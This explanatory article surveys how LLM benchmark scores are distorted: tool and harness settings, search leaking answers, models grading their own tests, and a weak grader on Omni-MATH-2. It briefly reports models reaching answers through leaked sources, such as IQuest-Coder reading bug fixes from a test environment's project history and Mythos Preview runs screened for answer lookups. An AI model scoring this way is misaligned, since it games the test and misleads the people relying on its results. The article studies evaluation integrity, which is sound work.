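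Even with the guarantee, models didn't always open the pages. Qwen3-8b answered from the snippets in the results list, without opening anything, in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. A closed-book test would not show this difference. Across all the models, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

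The researchers then put the right page in the prompt so that the models didn't need to search. On 50 claims that named an athlete's former club, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had the list of search results and never when it had the page. It could use the page correctly but hadn't opened it when working from the list. Qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt, so part of its problem was using the evidence.

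### Choosing questions that need a search

A benchmark of search skill needs questions that models can't answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues note that a question is certain to need search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. Walters and colleagues came close to meeting this condition for seven model configurations by using recent facts, though one model's maker had published no cutoff date, so they had to check the model's behaviour instead. A model trained a few months later may know the same facts. The FACTS team decided it couldn't guarantee that questions would require search for every model, because training data and cutoff dates differ between models.

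The FACTS Search team settled for questions that are likely to need search. The benchmark has 1,884 questions, some about obscure subjects and others that require several facts in sequence. For the largest subset, 932 questions, the team took simple questions and replaced the main name with a description. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Three people checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Finally, the team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

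The last filter guarantees only that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed each remaining question once. A model that recalls more facts may answer some of them without search, just as GPT-5.6 found clues in Ovcharov's exam questions that Claude Haiku had missed. The questions also depended less on search than the design suggests. Before the final filter, Gemini models of the time scored 30% on the two-step questions without search and 38% with it.

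Running each tested model on the same questions without tools shows how much of its score doesn't depend on searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports such runs for BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions meant to require sustained web browsing. Each model had four attempts, and a question counted as answered if at least one was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% without tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 rose 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose 49.4 points to 69.8%. Their similar final scores don't show that they are equally good at searching, because MiniMax M2.5 could already answer more than twice as many of the questions without tools.

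One success in four attempts is a generous standard, and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. Closed-book results also don't show whether a model knew the underlying facts or had seen the benchmark's answers in training, though in either case it didn't need to search.

The researchers also tested models on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models could still search, but they could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. The average score over six models fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that the models mainly use search to confirm what they already believe, and lose confidence when they can't. They may be right, since more than half of the models' search queries started from ideas in their own reasoning.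 But dropping an unsupported guess after a fruitless search is often sensible, even though it can lower a score that counts only right answers.

The new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, has 335 human-written questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. People who tried both tests solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

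The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp, 16.6 points behind GLM 5.1, but finished 3.7 points ahead of it on LiveBrowseComp. If the researchers are right that knowledge explains the change, DeepSeek v3.2 was better at searching than its BrowseComp score suggested. LiveBrowseComp will need new questions once its recent facts enter the training data of later models.

### Humanity's Last Exam

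Companies report scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, both with and without tools, so the benchmark's name alone isn't enough to identify a score. The table combines four sources. The scores for GPT-6 Astra, the two Fable models and Claude Opus 5 come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation. The DeepSeek scores are the company's own figures, quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Anthropic (2026) gives the score for Claude Opus 4.6 in a correction to that model's safety report.

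| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.0% |

Mythos Preview leads DeepSeek's model by 14.1 points without tools and by 4.7 with them. Search may have supplied knowledge that DeepSeek's model lacked, or DeepSeek may have used more helpful tools. LLM Reference notes that DeepSeek's model card doesn't describe the tool set, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The scores without tools are better evidence of what the models know, and neither set of scores is a controlled comparison of how well they use tools.

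Tools don't always add much on Humanity's Last Exam. In the *LiveBrowseComp* runs, which again allowed four attempts, Seed 2.0 answered 50.2% of the questions closed-book and gained 8.0 points with tools. MiniMax M2.5 gained 5.8 points, far less than the 28.5 it gained on BrowseComp. Many of the exam's questions are hard because of the reasoning they require, and a search engine helps little with those.

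With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages and run code. In these runs, its harness also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), up to a total of 3 million, so the model could work on a question for a very long time. Its gain of 7.9 points could come from any of these. Separate runs with only code and only search would show how much each contributed.

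### The harness is part of the tool policy

The rules on memory can matter as much as the rules on search or code. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's scores in two harnesses on the day of its launch in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of leaving the model to rely on its notes. Neither harness provides search or code execution.

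| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none in the second harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The harness also changes the measured effect of reasoning effort. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but makes almost no difference in the other, because the model already scores near the top of the scale there.

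OpenAI had argued for its own settings six weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It noticed that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model still received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

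Other benchmarks show smaller effects. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a test by the research organisation Epoch AI on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI's own post, *Why benchmarking is hard*, says that choices at every stage of testing make any two scores hard to compare.

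*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a smaller effect. Switching harnesses changed the share of coding tasks a given model solved by 0 to 8 points, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. But the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a harness can make a model too expensive to use even if it barely affects the score.

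### Equal tools or each model's best tools

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models under the same minimal conditions. It also expects a future system with human-level general intelligence to solve the games under those conditions. The FACTS team similarly says it connects every model to the same search engine, Brave, because scores depend so heavily on the search tool that using different tools would spoil the comparison.

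But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the same harness can greatly help some models while doing little for others, or even making them worse. Equal access to Tavily lowered GPT-5.4's score by 7.6 points and raised Qwen's by 23.6. A model may do badly with a shared tool because it is poor at searching, or because its maker trained it on a tool that works differently. Giving models the same tool removes differences in access, but the tool can still suit some models better than others.

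OpenAI argues that people comparing models should test them with the settings its customers use. ChatGPT doesn't discard the model's reasoning after every step, so a score from a harness that does is weak evidence of how well the product works. The weakness of this approach is that the score depends on both the model and the harness. When it rises, outsiders can't tell which improved, and every company has a reason to tune the harness to raise its score.

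The choice depends on the claim the score has to support. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. These scores support the claim that Astra is better than the other two at learning new games when a model can carry forward only its own notes. They don't show that Sol can't learn such games, since its score on the public set nearly tripled with different settings. A tester can conclude that a model can't do something only if it fails even with the best tools available.

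Astra's 99.9% supports the claim that a customer who runs Astra with OpenAI's settings has a system that can finish nearly all of these games efficiently. It is not a valid measure of Astra's lead over a model in another harness. Yet the results table in OpenAI's announcement puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without the warning about the harness. When Astra and Opus 5 run in the same harness, Astra leads by 32.5 points, less than half the 69.7-point gap in the table.

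The two approaches can be reported together, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. Astra built a small set of programs for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, partly because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

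Measuring a tool's effect requires testing the same model on the same questions with and without it, while holding everything else constant. GPT-5.4's gain of 21.5 points from OpenAI's search was measured this way. The gap between one company's closed-book score and another's score with tools doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models also differ.

### When search finds the benchmark's own answers

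According to The Decoder, Epoch AI warns that a model with access to the open web may find the original dataset or pages that republish parts of the problems. One lucky search can then answer a question that should take an hour of research. Answers seen in training raise a model's scores both with and without tools, but answers found through search raise only the score with tools, which makes the tools look more useful than they are. A closed-book run can't reveal this leak because the model can't search during it.

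Anthropic took serious precautions to stop Mythos Preview from looking up answers to Humanity's Last Exam. According to the notes on that evaluation, Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam from the model's search and page-opening tools. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a page. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong, even though the model might have solved some of those questions without looking them up.

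The known effect is small. When Anthropic improved its detection method and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6's results, it found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. But the number of undetected cases is unknown, because a blocklist only covers pages that somebody has noticed, and the model that reads the transcripts can miss cases too. A company that looks less carefully will also find fewer cases and report a higher score, so a difference of a point or two between companies on this exam means little.

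Answers can leak from the test environment as well as from the web. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the test environment was set up wrongly. The Decoder reports that the environment contained the complete history of each software project, including the later changes that fixed the bugs, and that the model read the solutions there. It needed only ordinary access to the project's files.

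Saved pages, like those Walters and colleagues used, greatly reduce the risk. Researchers can check the collection for leaked answers once, and every model sees the same evidence, although the test no longer measures how well a model handles the live web. Fresh questions help only for a while. The LiveBrowseComp questions are public, so a later model could find them online. FACTS Search keeps 994 of its 1,884 questions private, which also helps detect leaks. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, there would be reason to suspect that it had found the answers.

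## Models tested on benchmarks they wrote and graded

GPT-4 Turbo wrote AutoBencher's questions, graded the answers and took the test itself. A model in that position could benefit both from questions that suit it and from lenient grading of its own answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in machine translation, where one model can write a text, translate it and grade the translation.

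### The translation experiment

The researchers, from Google and ETH Zurich, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, following prompts that set the topic, style and length. All three models then translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. Xu and colleagues chose languages with fairly little training data because the models translate major languages too well to be told apart. On Chinese texts, Gemini gave each of the three models an average score of at least 5.998 out of 6.

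The experiment had three versions:

| Version | Who wrote the texts | What scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | The model | MetricX-QE, a separate neural network for scoring translations |
| Grading alone | People (sentences from a public test set, FLORES-200) | The model |
| Writing and grading | The model | The same model |

For each text, the researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 for the best translation, and then averaged the ranks. Let r(m, k) be the average rank of model m on the test run by model k. With n models, the self-bias of m is

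self-bias(m) = r(m, m) − (sum of r(m, k) over the other models k) / (n − 1).

The first term is the model's ranking of itself and the second is the mean ranking by its peers. Lower ranks are better, so a negative result means the model gives itself a better rank than its peers give it. The table gives the average ranks when each model both wrote and graded its test.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
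|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's peers gave it a mean rank of (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = 1.673, so its self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

Every model came first on its own test, so someone choosing a translation system would get a different answer depending on which model ran the test. Claude came last on both Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests. However, the margins come from a minority of close comparisons. The three ranks in each column would average 2 without ties, but they average about 1.4 to 1.5, so the models must often have shared a rank.

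The next table separates the effects of writing and grading.

| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading alone | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed a significantly larger self-bias when they both wrote and graded the benchmark than when they only wrote it. The significance test compares these two versions with each other, so it doesn't establish that the effect of writing alone differs from zero. Claude's −0.093 for writing alone may be chance.

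Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Claude's figures fit this, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced a larger self-bias than writing and grading together. The researchers warn that the grading-alone figures aren't directly comparable, because the texts were different. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a model's own grading adds bias to a test it wrote, but much weaker evidence that a model's own texts add bias to a test it grades.

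### Why a model might do better on its own texts

One possible cause is that a model avoids writing text it can't translate. The original prompt asked for a reference translation with each text, which could lead the model to write easier text. When the models wrote Bemba texts without translations, the average MetricX error score for Gemini's texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, while the score for Claude's rose only from 3.89 to 4.07. Gemini may have avoided difficult text when it had to provide a translation, or it may have written worse Bemba when it didn't. The self-bias remained without reference translations, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude, compared with −0.591, −0.202 and −0.617 with them.

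Xu and colleagues consider repetition more important. A model that knows a language poorly reuses a small set of words and phrases, and its translations may suit that set. They measured how many character sequences each text shared with the five most similar texts from each model. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against its own other texts and about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's, even though the topics varied.

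One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeated one word more than 50 times in a row, and Gemini translated it as a normal English sentence. About 22% of Gemini's texts had this kind of fault, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. But the published percentages imply that Gemini cleaned up only 12 of its 89 faulty texts in translation, while GPT-4.1 cleaned up 8 of the same texts and Claude 5. A difference of a few texts out of 400 can't explain much of Gemini's self-bias.

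The researchers tested the effect of repetition more generally by comparing the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most repetitive and with 50 random ones. The table leaves out the most repetitive set because no benchmark builder would choose it.

| Self-bias, Aymara and Bemba into English | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
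| Writing alone, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writing and grading, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Filtering the texts for variety reduced the bias from writing the benchmark in every model. The difference between the most varied and the most repetitive texts was statistically significant, but the improvement over a random choice was small. When the models also graded, filtering helped Gemini and had almost no effect on the other two. Filtering also requires four times as many texts as the benchmark will use.

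A grading model may also favour text it recognises as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that self-preference increases linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Xu and colleagues cite this as a likely cause but didn't test it.

Their results suggest that self-bias may also arise when a model misunderstands the language it translates from. When the models translated from English into Aymara and Bemba, self-bias was small and went in both directions, between −0.15 and 0.14. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the models' English texts. That can't explain why the bias from grading alone also shrank, from between −0.30 and −0.44 to between −0.11 and 0.10, because people wrote the texts used to measure it. A model that misunderstands a Bemba word will translate it wrongly, and as a grader it may accept the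 translation because it misunderstands the word in the same way. Translating from English would cause fewer such mistakes because the models understand English well.

### How much the peer ranking can establish

The three models' results with rarer languages may not apply to ordinary benchmarks. In a second experiment, the models wrote and graded open-ended questions for chatbots. With English questions, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, which supports the researchers' claim that it nearly vanishes in widely used languages. GPT-4.1's self-bias, however, was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba, so the language made almost no difference.

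The formula also has a weakness, because it uses the peers' rankings as its standard and the peers are biased themselves. Suppose three equally good models never tie, so each deserves an average rank of 2. Two grade fairly, but the third always ranks itself first, so it gives the other two an average rank of 2.5. A fair model then gets an average rank of 2 from itself, 2 from its fair peer and 2.5 from the biased one. Its self-bias is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, even though it grades fairly. Small negative values are therefore weak evidence that a model favors itself, and each published figure partly reflects the other models' bias.

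Xu and colleagues accept that human rankings would be a better standard but note that such rankings are often impractical for rare languages. Their method is safer when the evaluator model isn't grading itself or a close rival. All three models ranked the same three weaker, freely downloadable models in the same order.

### When the writer's mistakes become the reference answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, avoid the problem with peer opinion by comparing model-written tests with human-made ones. They generated multiple-choice questions with stored answers, so no model had to grade the responses. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the researchers divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is then

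relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test.

For example, a model might score 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 66% on the human-made test, where they average 60%. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.15. A positive number here means that the model gains from its own test, whereas in the translation experiment a negative number means this.

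The average self-bias of seven models was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures may be too low. A statistical check suggested that two of the models had seen material from the human-made mathematics benchmark in training, which would raise their scores on it and hide some of the advantage they gained from writing their own test.

Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time.

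| Possible source of bias | How they measured it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rewords human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | Another model, o3-mini, rewords and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers | The model supplies the answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but wrong reference answers clearly matter most. The second row is somewhat less certain because it relies on o3-mini in place of people.

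A small example shows why wrong reference answers help the model that wrote them. Two models each pick the right option on a question 60% of the time. When the first is wrong it always picks B, and when the second is wrong it always picks C. If the first model supplies the reference answer, its later answer matches with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The second model's answer matches with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the first model scores 16 points higher because it sometimes repeats its own wrong answer.

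The researchers prove a general version. Let T be the number of models and pᵢ(y) the probability that model i gives answer y. Let E₁ be the average probability that a model agrees with its own reference answer, and E₂ the same average when the reference answer comes from a random model in the group. Then

E₁ − E₂ = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models do at least as well on their own reference answers as on other models'. The advantage is greatest when the models answer very differently and zero when they all answer alike.

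The remedy, called Silencer, uses several models to write questions. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their reference answers after seeing the others' answers. The system then combines their tests, giving more weight to a test whose scores agree with those on the combined test. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Silencer used about 30% more tokens.

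Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. In mathematics, with the main method of generating questions, changing the questions and answers lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. The share of reference answers that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Silencer therefore mostly dilutes the bias. With seven writers and equal weights, each model writes only a seventh of the questions, but that still gives it a small advantage over a model that wrote none.

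### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A grader may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens, using questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming whose answers a program could check. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and saw each pair in both orders.

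The better a model was at answering the questions, the more accurately it graded. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answer with another when only one of the two was right. When it chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to make this mistake in mathematics and general knowledge, though the link was weaker in programming.

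Both percentages can be high because a strong model is seldom the one with the wrong answer. Suppose a grader picks its own answer in 95% of the pairs where it is right and 86% of those where it is wrong. Against a weak opponent, it might be right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 40. It then chooses itself about 946 times, and 912 of those choices are correct. Against an equally good opponent, it is right in 500 pairs and wrong in 500, and it chooses itself 905 times, though it should win only 500. Most of the seven opponents were fairly weak, so the 96.6% is little guide to comparisons between close rivals, which decide the top of a leaderboard.

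A grader that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to solve the question, and so might accept any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by repeating four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with an added control. They replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the grader preferred that one. On average, this general unreliability accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

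Some bias remained after the control. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for the 32-billion model. Three other models decided by vote which answers were inferior, so these figures are less certain than those for mathematics.

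The control also separates self-bias from general leniency. A grader is self-biased only to the extent that it accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. If it accepts wrong answers from every model, removing its own answers from the test won't fix its high false positive rate.

### Whether a more able grader is less biased

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much graders favor their own answers by using pairs of equally good answers, where a fair grader has no reason to choose its own. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They counted how often a grader chose its own answer both when it was shown first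 and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often the grader did this for a given answer when other models had written both.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs and the chosen outside answer in 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −0.229 against itself. Altogether, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

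Seven of the 20 models failed a basic check, which required picking the clearly better answer in at least 80% of pairs. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08 and three were in between. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot a better answer predicted its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both picked the better answer in 82% of the clear cases, but had biases of 0.024 and 0.226 respectively.

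These results again use other models' opinions as the standard. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.658), although human judgements of whether two answers were equally good matched theirs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If the two models overrated Claude's answers, Claude may have been right to reject them. The study's breakdown by type of task is even less reliable, because one table lists a Qwen model's bias in text generation as 0.86 and another lists it as 0.336.

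Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues agree that a model can be good at recognising better answers and still favour its own, but they disagree about how this bias changes with ability. Chen and colleagues found that it rose with ability when the grader's answer was wrong, while Yang and colleagues found no clear relation and many models that marked down their own answers. The two measures differ enough to explain this. Chen and colleagues' measure includes cases where the grader couldn't solve the question, while Yang and colleagues' uses pairs of equally good answers, where the choice is mostly a matter of taste, such as between two similar explanations of how to clean a showerhead with vinegar.

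The studies also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. It reduced undeserved self-preference in Chen and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics and programming, where a grader can work through the problem again and find its mistake. It sometimes made the bias slightly worse in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it helps after applying their control. Yang and colleagues had more success having the grader pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by 31.5% on average.

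Chen and colleagues recommend choosing graders that are good at the task, and Yang and colleagues recommend testing them for neutrality. A benchmark builder needs both checks because a more capable grader has fewer wrong answers of its own to prefer, but it isn't necessarily impartial when it is wrong.

Results for newer models are just as mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten graders. Before any controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it. This measure is similar to Xu and colleagues' and can also reflect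 the outside graders' bias.

Hiding the models' names gave little protection against self-preference in the medical study. Self-preference was about 8% lower when the names were shown. The graders also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so replacing a grader with a related model from the same company may not remove the bias.

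## Omni-MATH-2: a grader weaker than the models it marks

A grader that isn't biased towards any model can still distort a ranking if it isn't good enough at the subject to recognise a right answer. Omni-Judge, a small model trained to grade olympiad mathematics, did well in its first tests in 2024. But when researchers compared it with a stronger grader on five leading models in January 2026, the top-scoring model depended on which grader was used.

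### The first tests of Omni-Judge

*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,428 competition problems, from school contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a sample of 200, about a quarter of the answers were too complicated for a program to extract and compare easily. For example, one reference answer is m ≠ 1, where m is a positive integer. A model that answers "every integer from 2 upwards" is right, but the grader has to take into account that m is a positive integer. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o as the grader. A program that compares mathematical expressions rejected 545 of the 2,598 answers by OpenAI's o1-mini that GPT-4o accepted.

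Gao and colleagues built Omni-Judge to do the same job more cheaply. According to its model card, *Omni-Judge*, it is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on 17,618 of GPT-4o's gradings. It receives the problem, the reference answer and the tested model's solution, then outputs the final answer it found in that solution, a verdict of true or false, and a justification.

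On about 2,200 new gradings, Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o 91% of the time and ranked eight models in the same order. On 100 answers that students had labelled by hand, it matched the labels 86% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

These results don't show how well Omni-Judge would grade strong models. The 100 answers came from three models that got only 26% to 36% of the benchmark right. Even a grader that marked every answer wrong would probably match most of the labels, so the 86% agreement tells us little about how often Omni-Judge marked a correct answer wrong. The shared ranking was also easy to achieve because the eight models' accuracies ranged widely, from 19% to 61%.

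### Repairing the questions

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) first cleaned the Omni-MATH benchmark. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer. The result is Omni-MATH-2, and the 4,181 untagged problems form its filtered version. Of the tagged problems, 115 ask for a proof, 61 include an image, 54 ask for an estimate and 25 have another defect, such as being a duplicate. A few have more than one tag. The original annotators had instructions to discard proof questions but missed many.

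In one of the estimation problems, contestants estimate how many integers up to 1,000,000 are "almost-square" and earn points for coming close. GPT-5 estimated 143,498, and the true number is 130,348. The contest's formula gives that estimate 18.44 points out of 25, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

A stronger grader doesn't fix problems like these. GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information to answer 28 of the 61 image problems, and a manual check of the text confirmed this. GPT-5 mini, the stronger grader in the study, marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both graders compared each reply with a stored answer, which can't show whether the question is answerable.

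Another tagged question asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem at a particular contest in 2023. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, 22, without having the contest papers. Ballon and colleagues say this suggests a risk of data leakage, meaning the model may have seen the answer in training.

### Two graders, two rankings

Ballon and colleagues had five models answer the 4,181 filtered problems, then graded every answer with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini.

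| | Omni-Judge | Rank | GPT-5 mini | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 3 | 89.93% | 1 | +6.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 1 | 86.87% | 2 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 2 | 84.53% | 3 | +1.06 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 4 | 82.95% | 4 | +5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 5 | 79.29% | 5 | +4.36 |

Switching the grader from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed only Gemini's place relative to the other models. Gemini was already almost level with GPT-5 under Omni-Judge, with a gap of 0.04 points, or two answers. The important change is that Gemini went from 3.6 points behind Kimi under Omni-Judge to 3.1 points ahead under GPT-5 mini.

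The two graders' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. GPT-5 mini scored Gemini about 12 points higher on these than Omni-Judge did, but Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 and Kimi higher scores than GPT-5 mini did. So Omni-Judge is sometimes too strict with hard problems, but it also accepts wrong answers, which models give more often when the problems are hard.

The graders also worked under different conditions. Omni-Judge used its original prompt and could write at most 300 tokens. The prompt, solution and verdict together had to fit into 4,096 tokens, which may have been too few for some long solutions. GPT-5 mini used a prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, with a field for its reasoning before the verdict, whereas Omni-Judge gives its verdict first and then justifies it. The experiment therefore compares two grading procedures that differ in more than the models' ability.

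### What the audit covered

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 11 cases the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, and in 3 the question was unclear. Excluding these 14 cases, the study reports that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. According to the published counts, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases and GPT-5 mini in the other three. But 86 cases should remain after the exclusions, so the counts omit two. If Omni-Judge was right in both, the figure falls to 94.2%.

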